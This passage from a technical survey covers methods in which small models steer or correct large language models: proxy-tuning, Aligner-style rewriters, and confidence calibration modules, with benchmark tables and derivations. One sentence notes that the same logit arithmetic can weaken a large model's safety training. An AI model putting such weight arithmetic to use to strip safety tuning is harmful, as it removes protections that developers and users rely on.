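*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) introduced the subtraction. It used one copy of GPT-2 trained on toxic comments, the "anti-expert", and another trained on harmless comments, the "expert". With $\alpha = 2$, the share of prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%, the best result among the methods compared. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32. The expert alone still produced toxic text for 46% of prompts, so most of the benefit came from contrasting it with the anti-expert. A pair built from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity just as well, though it raised perplexity to 38. Training with about 650 toxic comments was enough to match the best earlier method.

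In *emulated fine-tuning* (2023), Mitchell and colleagues used ordinary chat models instead of models trained for one attribute. They combined small tuned models with large untuned ones from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, the largest with 180 billion weights. On average, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less, and depended more on the size of the tuned model. GPT-4 scored the answers. It agreed with human raters only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, although a closer check of 30 disagreements found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

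Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave the method its most common name, *proxy-tuning*, in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They computed the log-ratio of the next-token probabilities from the chat-tuned and untuned versions of Llama 2 7B, then added it to the log-probabilities of the untuned 13B and 70B models. On average across five measures from standard benchmarks, this closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned models at 13B and 88% at 70B.

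### How much the large model contributes

The 88% looks less impressive given that the tuned 7B model alone would close about 76% of the gap at 70B by the same measure. The table also includes tests in which Liu, Han and colleagues tuned the 7B model for a particular task or used a version specialized in code. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | Tuned 7B alone | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
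|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM mathematics, chat tuning | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| GSM mathematics, task tuning | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| TriviaQA, task tuning | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| CodexEval programming | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
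| DS-1000 programming | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning did best on trivia, where the large model already contained the facts and only its way of answering had to change. It also beat direct tuning on open TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. In mathematics with chat tuning, it closed only about half the gap with direct tuning. In programming, the proxy-tuned models beat the 7B specialist in just one of four comparisons across the two large models. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in a domain. Directly tuned 70B models scored far higher on code, so size does help when the large model itself is trained.

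Proxy-tuning changed the 13B model's top choice at only 13.5% of tokens in mathematics problems and 24.6% in the toxicity test, most often near the start of an answer. In equations, it shifted probabilities more than twice as much on the left side, which sets up the calculation, as on the right, which gives the result. Correcting only the first few tokens worked poorly because the untuned model soon went back to repeating itself.

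A weak pair can sometimes improve a much stronger model. Liu, Han and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on news articles retrieved for multiple-choice questions about recent events. Its accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%, still far below GPT-3.5's 54.2%. Adding the pair's log-ratio still raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 56.5%, a small but statistically clear gain. The small model had information that GPT-3.5 lacked, which is an easier situation than when a supervisor knows less about everything.

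### Transferring long reasoning

More recent work tries to transfer long written reasoning, in which a model backtracks and checks its steps. *RAST* (2025) takes the log-ratio from a small model before and after reinforcement learning and adds it to a larger base model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to guide Qwen2.5 32B, which is 21 times larger.

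Across six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the small reasoning model averaged 33.1% and the large model 35.0%. The combination averaged 42.5% and beat each model alone on every test, so this time it gained from both. Forcing the large model to continue by inserting "Wait" produced no such gain and often sent it into loops.

Still, the small pair closed only 30% of the gap to a 32B model trained directly on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which averaged 60.2%. It closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model trained on just 1,000 examples. A log-ratio can apparently prompt a large model to check its work, but it can't replace training the model to reason well.

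The method transfers whatever tuning did to the small model, so the same arithmetic can also weaken a large model's safety training.

### When the correction fits only the small model

A log-ratio measures how much tuning changed the small model, but the large model may need a smaller change. Suppose the right answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" half the time, but the untuned small model gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Tuning corrects this to 50%, so the ratios are 0.625 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no". Applying these ratios to a large model that already gave each answer 50% lowers its probability of "yes" to 20%, so it now underestimates "yes".

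In *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025) used eleven classification and question-answering datasets to test how well these corrections fit. They compared plain proxy-tuning with *consistent proxy tuning*, an earlier remedy that trains the small model on the combined logits. With this training, the small model has little to correct on examples the large model already answers well.

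That remedy needs the large model's logits for every training example, which is expensive through a paid interface. Xie and colleagues avoid most of the calls to the large model by predicting its logits with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar known examples and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They select about 1% of the training examples, skipping any whose embedding or small-model output is close to that of one already chosen. They train the Gaussian process on the large model's logits for this subset, then use its predictions in place of the large model's logits. When a prediction is highly uncertain, they call the large model instead.

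The table gives average accuracy over the eleven datasets. The second column shows the smaller model with all its weights fine-tuned, working alone.

| Small → large model | Fine-tuned small model alone | Untuned large model | Plain proxy-tuning | Consistent proxy tuning | With Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → 13B | 85.3 | 55.9 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → v0.2 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
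| Qwen3 8B → 14B | 90.8 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B → 32B | 90.8 | 79.3 | 87.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 |

Plain proxy-tuning did worse than the fine-tuned small model in all four pairs, and with Qwen3 it also did worse than the untuned large model. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 84.9% to 69.3%. Training on the combined logits recovered most of these losses, but the best method still beat the small model alone by at most two points. It did slightly worse than the small model in the Mistral pair, where both models have seven billion weights.

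The Gaussian process used less than 2% of the calls to the large model that consistent proxy tuning needs for training. This reduction applies only to training, since the finished system still needs the large model's logits for every question. It is unclear how much the Gaussian process learns about the large model. On CoLA, accuracy held up even when Xie and colleagues made 2 calls for 8,551 training examples, which made the Gaussian process a very crude copy of the large model. They suggest that the copy still captures broad patterns and that its noise makes training more robust. If the noise does help, part of the gain may have little to do with the large model's knowledge.

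Zhang and colleagues also tried to tailor their small reasoning model to the large one. They collected mathematics problems that one model solved and the other didn't, then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the correct solution, whichever model had written it. This teaches the small model to fix the large model's errors without disturbing its correct answers. The average score across the six tests rose from 42.5% to 43.5%, but the training problems were all mathematical, and the programming score fell from 54.1% to 52.4%.

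### Models with different vocabularies

The arithmetic fails if the models use different tokenizers. One fix is to match each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues matched the tokens once, in advance, and used their Qwen-based pair to guide models from the Llama, OLMo and EXAONE families. Accuracy on MATH-500 improved in all three families, by up to 25.9 points. But matching by spelling is only approximate, since a single token in one vocabulary may be two or three tokens in the other.

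Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, avoid matching tokens. Their method, ByteSampler, converts each model's predictions into probabilities for the next *byte*, the basic unit computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. All text is made up of the same 256 possible bytes, so after this conversion all models share a vocabulary.

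The difficulty is that a token can run past the end of the text so far. After "hypot", the next byte might begin a new token or fall inside a longer one such as "hypothesis". ByteSampler lists every valid token sequence that covers the text, allowing only the last token to extend beyond it. For each possible next byte, it then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte. The list stays short because a tokenizer splits a given text in only one way, which rules out most sequences.

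Hayase and colleagues used OLMo 2 1B, before and after instruction tuning, to steer the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the combination scored 76.6%, compared with 55.3% for Llama alone and 51.9% for the tuned small model. On MMLU, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for Llama and 35.2% for the small model. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so much of the gain over Llama probably came from learning to reason and answer in the required format. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, the combination and the small model both scored 33.5%. Hayase and colleagues didn't test a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unknown how much of the gap between the untuned and tuned Llama the combination closed.

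Generating text byte by byte is slower than generating it token by token. English averages about 4.5 characters per token, so the model takes several times as many steps.

### Ratios of very small probabilities

Both small models give most of the vocabulary almost no probability, and their estimates there are unreliable. The ratio of two such estimates can still be large. If tuning happens to raise a token's probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the tuned small model will still almost never write it, but the ratio is 100. If the large model gave that token 1% and the other tokens' ratios are close to 1, the token's probability rises to about 50%.

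Liu, Sap and colleagues protect against this by first discarding all but the large model's likely tokens. The small models can then reorder the remaining tokens but can't bring back a discarded one. Mitchell and colleagues tried a milder filter, which left a token's probability in the tuned small model unadjusted if it was already low. A filter that kept the most likely tokens adding up to 95% of the probability reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt. Stricter filters at 90% and 80% raised them to about 0.35. With 256 prompts per dataset, these results don't show a clear benefit.

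Filtering can also block useful changes. When Liu, Han and colleagues tuned their small model on mathematics problems, it learned to put four hash marks before each final answer. The untuned large model would rarely write these, but more than 99% of proxy-tuned answers included them. A filter that allowed only the large model's likely tokens could have blocked the new format.

### Correcting only the uncertain tokens

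Proxy-tuning runs three models for every token. In Liu, Han and colleagues' tests, a proxy-tuned 13B model took about 2.4 times as long to generate text as a directly tuned one, and a proxy-tuned 70B model took 1.5 times as long. The relative slowdown shrinks as the large model grows. Running the three models at the same time removed most of the delay, but required three processors instead of one.

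Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay with *speculative decoding*. The tuned small model drafts several tokens, and the other two models check the draft in one pass. The program keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, then starts a new one. With eight-token drafts, the speed on one set of questions rose from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, faster than the 70B model alone without speculative decoding. This works because the tuned small model and the full combination agree on most tokens.

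If most tokens need no correction, a program could also skip them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, do this with a *value model*, which reads a partial answer and predicts how good the finished answer will be. At a token that needs steering, the program takes the large model's ten most likely candidates and reweights them:

$$p(w) \propto p_L(w)\,e^{V(\text{text}+w)}$$

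This has the same form as the reward formula, with the predicted value $V$ in place of the log-ratio. But a value model outputs one number per text, so it must score each of the ten candidates separately. A pair of small language models scores the whole vocabulary in two passes. When the value model is as large as the language model, steering every token takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary generation.

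Hu and colleagues use *entropy*, $-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, to decide where to intervene. Entropy is high when the large model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the value model intervenes when it exceeds a threshold. Thresholds around 1.0 worked best. The earlier distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, just high enough for the value model to intervene. For 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.23, so the large model would continue alone. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random, by position or by attention patterns.

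The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering 20% was often enough to match the best of eight complete answers, with roughly a quarter of the computation. The main advantage of steering only some tokens (sparse steering) is that it takes less computation, and the evidence that it also improves quality is weaker. When GPT-4o rated answers out of 10 in six comparisons, sparse and full steering scored within 0.22 points of each other in five, and sparse steering led by 0.51 in the other.

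In these main tests, the value model was as large as the model it steered. Hu and colleagues also used a 4B value model to steer Qwen3 8B and 14B, and a 3B one to steer Llama 3.1 8B. They report strong results, often while steering even fewer tokens. The steered models were at most 3.5 times the size of their value models, a much smaller difference than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Entropy measures how unsure the large model is, not whether it is right. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can strongly affect the rest of an answer. If the large model is confidently wrong at such a token, the program doesn't use the value model, even if the value model would have caught the error.

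## Small models that rewrite a large model's answers

A corrector that works on text uses only the question and the large model's answer to write a better answer, so it doesn't need logits. Shang and colleagues' detoxifier works this way.

*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, LMCor, built from a model with 250 million weights. The large model, PaLM 62B, writes five candidate answers. The small model reads the task and all five candidates, then writes a final version that can combine parts of several. On a grammar-correction test, this raised PaLM's score from 59.9 to 62.5, while the same small model trained to do the task alone scored 59.4.

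As with proxy-tuning, it is important to compare the combined system with the small model alone. In news summarization, LMCor raised PaLM's score from 10.5 to 16.5, but the small model alone scored 17.0. Vernikos and colleagues suspect that PaLM's poor drafts made LMCor's summaries worse.

### Learning to edit instead of to answer

LMCor needs training data for each task. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a general corrector to make answers more helpful and less harmful. They gathered 27,000 questions, had several open models answer them, and had the answers revised according to written principles. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama 2 70B Chat 7%. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged. This produced about 50,000 triples of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$.

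Training has two stages. In the warm-up, the target is the original answer itself, so the small model learns to copy. It then trains on the triples and learns when to depart from copying. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning, except that the small model $\mu$ sees the original answer as well as the question:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

Ji and colleagues justify this loss by considering the large model $\pi$ and the corrector as one system. The chance that the system produces $y_c$ is a sum over every answer $y$ the large model might have written, so it is at least as large as any single term:

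$$\sum_{y} \mu(y_c \mid y, x)\,\pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Only $\mu$ changes during training, so raising $\mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)$ raises the lower limit on the system's chance of giving the corrected answer. The limit is very loose, though. If the large model gave each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, $\pi(y_o \mid x)$ would be about $10^{-30}$. Evidence that the method works therefore has to come from experiments.

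Editing should be easier to learn than answering because the draft already supplies most of the facts, structure and wording, so the small model has to learn only what to change. LMCor offers some direct evidence from grammar correction. With 1,000 training examples, it scored 15 points higher than the same small model trained without PaLM's drafts. Both still did worse than PaLM, and LMCor needed about 10,000 examples to match it.

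Ji and colleagues found that Aligner's hidden states also contain a direction that controls how much it edits. Adding or subtracting this direction moved the output between a near copy of the original answer and a heavy rewrite.

### Which answers Aligner improved

Ji and colleagues trained correctors of three sizes and applied each to 11 large models without retraining. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the answers before and after correction. The score is a *net win rate*, the percentage of answers that improved minus the percentage that got worse. The table shows this score averaged over the 11 models. Each of the two safety columns also averages over two sets of risky questions.

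| Corrector | Helpfulness, safety questions | Harmlessness, safety questions | Empathy | Dialogue summaries | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 17.9 | 21.5 | 66.6 | 36.4 | 4.5 |
| 7B | 21.9 | 23.8 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 4.0 |
| 13B | 20.2 | 26.0 | 85.6 | 59.8 | 6.0 |

The 7B corrector's average gain in helpfulness is given in the paper's abstract as 68.9%, which matches the average of the empathy and summary columns. The gain on safety questions was about a third as large. Corrector size made little difference on safety questions but mattered more for summaries, where the small model has to understand a long conversation.

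The results vary much more between large models. The next table shows the 7B corrector's effect on six of them, with the same two averages for safety questions. The last column gives the change in average answer length, but Ji and colleagues don't specify which corrector size they used to measure it.

| Large model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Gain on MATH | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
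| Alpaca 7B | 36.6 | 58.9 | 9.4% | −1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 25.0 | 44.8 | 4.4% | −6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.7 | 3.3 | 2.4% | −26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 0.4% | +35% |
| GPT-4 | 17.5 | 26.9 | 0.1% | +61% |
| Claude 2 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 0.3% | +239% |

The corrector made answers from Alpaca, which had no safety training, much safer. It barely improved the safety of answers from Llama 2 70B Chat, which already had such training. On mathematics, it helped the weaker open models but made almost no difference to the three commercial ones.

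A net win rate also doesn't show how many answers got worse. A score of 20% could mean that 20 answers in 100 improved and the rest stayed the same, or that 60 improved and 40 got worse.

### Could the judge have preferred the corrector's style?

GPT-4 wrote a large share of the corrections used to train Aligner and also helped to judge the results, so it could have favored answers that resembled its own. Ji and colleagues checked this with a double-blind human evaluation of the 2B corrector on four large models. For GPT-4's answers, the gain in harmlessness was 25.4% when judged by people and 29.2% when judged by GPT-4, and the gain in helpfulness was 14.0% and 12.5%, respectively. The figures for the other three models were also close, so GPT-4's preference for its own phrasing probably explains little of the result.

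However, people and GPT-4 may both prefer longer answers. Claude 2's answers more than tripled in length and had by far the largest gain in helpfulness. In one printed example, GPT-4 refuses a request in one line, and the corrector expands the refusal into a paragraph of warnings and suggestions. Length can't explain all the gains, because Alpaca's answers improved without getting longer. The 2B corrector also raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%.

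A large model can also revise its own answers. When Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 critique and rewrite its answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% using the 7B corrector, but harmlessness rose by only 15.3%, compared with 26.9% using the corrector. Self-revision may compare better with small correctors now, since *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that newer models are increasingly able to correct themselves, although repeated rounds bring diminishing returns.

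Aligner's success is also weaker evidence for oversight than it seems, because the small model learned to correct GPT-4 from GPT-4's own edits and from people. It did not have to identify errors in a more capable model's answers without that help.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner can't start until the large model has finished, which delays the first word the user sees, as *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It also leaves the large model no chance to build on a correction. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, change both by correcting each sentence as it appears:

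1. The large model reads the question $q$ and the answer so far, $p$, and writes the next sentence, $y_1$.
2. The small model reads all three and writes a corrected sentence, $y_2$, which may be a copy.
3. The program adds $y_2$ to $p$, and the large model continues from there.

The training data come from the same kind of process, in which large models wrote sentences and GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 110B revised them. The loss is the Aligner loss applied to a single sentence, $-\log A(y_2 \mid y_1, q+p)$, where $A$ is the small model.

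A small model can fix an algebra slip in one line and leave the rest of the solution to the large model. An 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on MATH problems by 3.5 points, from 47.1%. A 70B corrector raised it by 3.6 points in the same number of rounds, so the extra size hardly helped. Lou and colleagues conclude that the large model already has most of the necessary knowledge. Extra practice on similar problems doesn't seem to explain the gains, because on Llama 3 8B their method raised accuracy by 5.8 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered it by 0.5 and DPO raised it by 0.3.

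Lou and colleagues also trained Aligner and proxy-tuning on the mathematics task. Stream Aligner gained more than either at every size they tried, and with a 2B corrector it roughly matched Aligner with a 70B corrector. Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to produce its first token.

The results on helpfulness are harder to assess. With a 2B corrector on Llama 2 70B Chat, the paper reports the largest gain as 41.2% in some places and 76.1% in another. Both figures are the best result over several rounds, with GPT-4 as the judge. After more rounds, helpfulness fell because the answers became too wordy.

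Lou and colleagues also report that mathematics accuracy rises with the number of corrections. But each round of correction adds only one sentence, and an answer that stops after a few rounds is often incomplete, so part of the rise would occur even if the corrector copied every sentence unchanged.

Feeding corrections back is risky because a bad correction becomes part of the text the large model builds on. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' partial solutions. All the models sometimes recovered, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

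### Why a better large model is harder to correct

Suppose a large model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly. A corrector repairs a share $r$ of the wrong answers and breaks a share $d$ of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

With $r = 30\%$ and $d = 3\%$, the corrector adds 13.5 points to the accuracy of a model that is right half the time. It adds only 0.3 points at 90% accuracy and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points at 95%. Both rates are the same in all three cases, but a more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to break.

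Vernikos and colleagues trained LMCor on the outputs of PaLM 62B, then applied it to two other sizes of PaLM on a grammar test.

| Large model | Alone | With LMCor |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| PaLM 62B | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| PaLM 540B | 65.4 | 65.2 |

Stream Aligner's gains in mathematics also shrink when the model it corrects is larger. Its 8B corrector added 11.3 points to Llama 3 8B, which started at 13.8% accuracy, but only 3.5 points to the 70B model. This is only partly because the larger model made fewer errors. The corrector eliminated about 13% of the smaller model's errors but only 7% of the larger one's, so the larger model's errors were probably also harder to fix.

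Aligner's effects on helpfulness and harmlessness don't follow the same pattern, since GPT-4 gained more than GPT-3.5. Those scores depend on tone, caution and detail, and a judge can still fault a capable model on these.

### When the corrector solves the problem again

In *DICE*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested correctors on reasoning tasks and on a newer large model, GPT-4.1-mini. Answers had to follow a strict XML format, and any that didn't were counted as wrong. They compared an Aligner-style corrector with their own method, DICE, using a small model with 1.5 billion weights for each. They trained both to correct Qwen2.5 72B and then applied them to other models. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test and the average over five tests. The large models working alone saw two examples of the format.

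| Large model | GSM8K: alone | GSM8K: Aligner-style | GSM8K: DICE | Average: alone | Average: Aligner-style | Average: DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 52.0 | 81.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 54.8 | 92.2 | 62.5 | 63.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.2 | 55.2 | 97.0 | 81.1 | 64.8 | 81.7 |

The Aligner-style corrector cut GPT-4.1-mini's GSM8K score by 41 points. After correction, all three large models scored nearly the same, not far above the 46.4% that a small model of this size achieved alone. The corrector seems to have made little use of the drafts and largely reworked the problems from scratch, which limited the scores to what a small model can do.

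This was a harsh test of Aligner because Li and colleagues trained the corrector on only about 1,000 questions per dataset. They used the benchmarks' own solutions as targets instead of light edits of the large model's answers, and they do not describe first training the corrector to copy answers. Ji and colleagues did train their version to copy, and it left GPT-4's mathematics score almost unchanged. The contrast suggests that whether a small corrector is safe to use depends heavily on teaching it to leave good answers alone.

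DICE does this by having the small model analyze the draft before it writes the final answer. The small model first learns from examples of such analyses that led to the right answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct formatting and a correct answer. DICE changed a correct answer to a wrong one in fewer than 2% of cases on every dataset. Li and colleagues found much higher rates for the Aligner-style corrector and for CoBB, another small corrector, and call the problem the "over-correction dilemma". CoBB lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average from 81.1% to 75.3%.

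The share of correct drafts in the training data also matters. With both Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1-mini, the small model did worse on MATH when a quarter of the drafts were correct than when half were. A corrector trained on mostly wrong drafts probably learns to treat every draft as unreliable.

Even DICE added only 0.6 points to GPT-4.1-mini's average, which could easily be chance on tests of 229 to 500 questions. On MATH, it raised the share of answers in the correct format from 78.6% to 99.4%, but accuracy rose by only 2 points. Either most of the badly formatted answers were wrong anyway, or the corrector made some correct answers wrong. GPT-4.1-mini is far from the strongest model of its generation, so these results are weak evidence of how well small correctors would work with the best models of 2026.

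Large models can overcorrect too. In grammar correction, *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes small trained models as too cautious and large ones as too eager. Its method uses that eagerness by telling a large model to find as many errors as it can, then refining the result in a second step.

### Repairing errors without detecting them

Suppose a corrector can't tell right answers from wrong ones. It rewrites a share $e$ of them at random, and its new answers are right with probability $s$. Accuracy changes from $a$ to

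$$(1-e)\,a + e\,s$$

This is an improvement only if $s > a$, that is, if the small model is more accurate than the large one. A less accurate corrector can help only if it has some ability to detect errors.

Finding an error can be easier than producing a correct answer. A small model might detect that two lines of a calculation are inconsistent even if it couldn't have planned the solution. Comparing several candidate answers can also help, because a detail that appears in only one of them is more suspect. If the small model is better at a specific task, such as following a format or a house style, it can improve the answer even when it rewrites all of it. None of this helps with a plausible error that the small model would have made too.

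Some newer systems detect errors in a separate step. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a general scheme in which a critic model reads the question and answer and writes feedback, which another model uses to revise the answer. *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (2026) adjusts the amount of revision to the difficulty of the question, because revising every answer equally can make correct answers to easy questions wrong.

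*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to Aligner's original purpose. A *router* sorts each answer into one of six types of harm and passes it to a corrector trained for that type. If the router finds no harm, the system can return the original answer unchanged, so a corrector can't make it worse. The router's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was above 80% across the six types. The router and correctors are small sets of weights added inside the large model. This lets them reuse its computation, but customers can't use the method on models they can reach only through a provider's interface.

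## Small modules that correct a large model's confidence

The modules in this section estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, which is useful to know before correcting it. Most of them don't change the answer. "Calibration" here means confidence calibration.

### What expected calibration error measures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, a gap of 20 points. It answers another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 33 right, or 66%, a gap of 6 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

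$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| = \frac{100}{150}\times 20\% + \frac{50}{150}\times 6\% \approx 15.3\%$$

ECE depends on the choice of bins, which varies between papers, so an ECE is best compared with others from the same paper.

A useful module needs both a low ECE and a high AUROC, because confidence with a low ECE may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) prompted Vicuna 7B to describe its confidence in words on CoQA, a reading test. When it complied, its ECE rounded to zero, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.48, about the same as guessing.

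### Dividing by a temperature

The standard remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by one number $\tau$, chosen using questions with known answers. If a question has two possible answers, 90% confidence means their logits differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. A difference of $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$ corresponds to 70% confidence, so setting $\tau$ to about 2.6 lowers 90% confidence to 70%.

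Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the options in the same order, so the top answer never changes. Accuracy therefore stays the same, unless the program samples its answers.

A single temperature can't fix every error in confidence. In the example above, a temperature of 2.6 also lowers the confidence of the 60% answers to 54%, although 66% of them were right. Overall ECE falls from 15.3% to about 4%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy for those answers doubles from 6 points to 12.

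### Why preference training makes models overconfident

Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. If 70% of comparable texts continue with A and the rest with B, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%.

Training on human preferences has a different optimum. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works it out for two competing answers. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. The usual preference model turns this into a reward gap of $\ln(7/3)$, and the best KL-penalized solution multiplies the odds of A by

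$$e^{\ln(7/3)/\beta} = (7/3)^{1/\beta}$$

The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for $\beta$. At 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, so a model that initially gave A a 50% probability would end up giving it 99.98%. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes the model toward it even when people only mildly prefer A.

Current measurements fit this account, with some complications. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3 4B Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning and had an average ECE of 16.3% on seven tests. They compared three ways of training it further on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the ECE to 3.4%, DPO to 11.7% and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to 13.5%. AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 with supervised fine-tuning, barely changed with GRPO and fell slightly with DPO.

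Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make a model's confidence less reliable. But expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both methods, partly because accuracy rose, and the starting model was already overconfident. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to correct overconfidence than about what causes it.

It also shows that overconfidence makes it hard to control how often a model looks up documents. In the experiment, the model did a lookup whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

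Supervised fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. *LitCab* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) reports that Vicuna 13B, which is LLaMA 13B fine-tuned on conversations that users shared, had a higher ECE than LLaMA 13B on seven of eight tasks. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on examples from the same seven benchmarks they tested on, which probably helped a good deal.

### Early designs that leave the answer alone

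Three designs from 2023 and 2024 keep the large model frozen and train a small module to estimate confidence. None of them changes the large model's answer.

*Thermometer* reads the large model's final hidden states. Temperature scaling needs labelled examples from each new task, and Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, set out to do without them. A small network $\psi$ reads the final hidden state $\phi(x_n)$ for each of the task's $N$ questions and outputs a number. The average of these numbers is the temperature for the whole task:

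$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi\big(\phi(x_n)\big)$$

Training adjusts $\psi$ on other tasks with known answers to maximize the probability of the right answers at the predicted temperatures. For a new task, the network needs only the questions.

Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU after training it on the other 56. The average ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 26.0% to 7.8%, close to the 6.2% they got by tuning the temperature on the test answers themselves. However, a single temperature tuned on the other subjects achieved most of this improvement without a network, lowering ECE to 11.9%. On questions with free-form answers, ECE was 6.5% with Thermometer and 7.1% with the single temperature. About 30 labelled examples per subject were enough for ordinary temperature scaling to match Thermometer.

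The temperatures predicted from the 7B model also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B models in the same family. A temperature is a single number, so it can be transferred between models without an alignment map, but the larger models must be overconfident on roughly the same subjects and to a similar degree.

*LitCab* also reads the final hidden state $h$, but it produces a separate correction for every token in the vocabulary:

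$$u' = u + Wh + b$$

This resembles PALC's correction, but Liu and colleagues apply it only after the large model has written an answer using its original logits. They then use the corrected logits to recompute the probability of each token in the answer, and take the geometric mean of those probabilities as the confidence. For Llama 2 7B, $W$ and $b$ together have about 131 million weights, just under 2% of the number in the model itself.

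For each question, training compares the confidence $\hat p(y)$ in a correct answer with the confidence $\hat p(y')$ in several wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{y'} \max\big(0,\; 1 + \hat p(y') - \hat p(y)\big)$$

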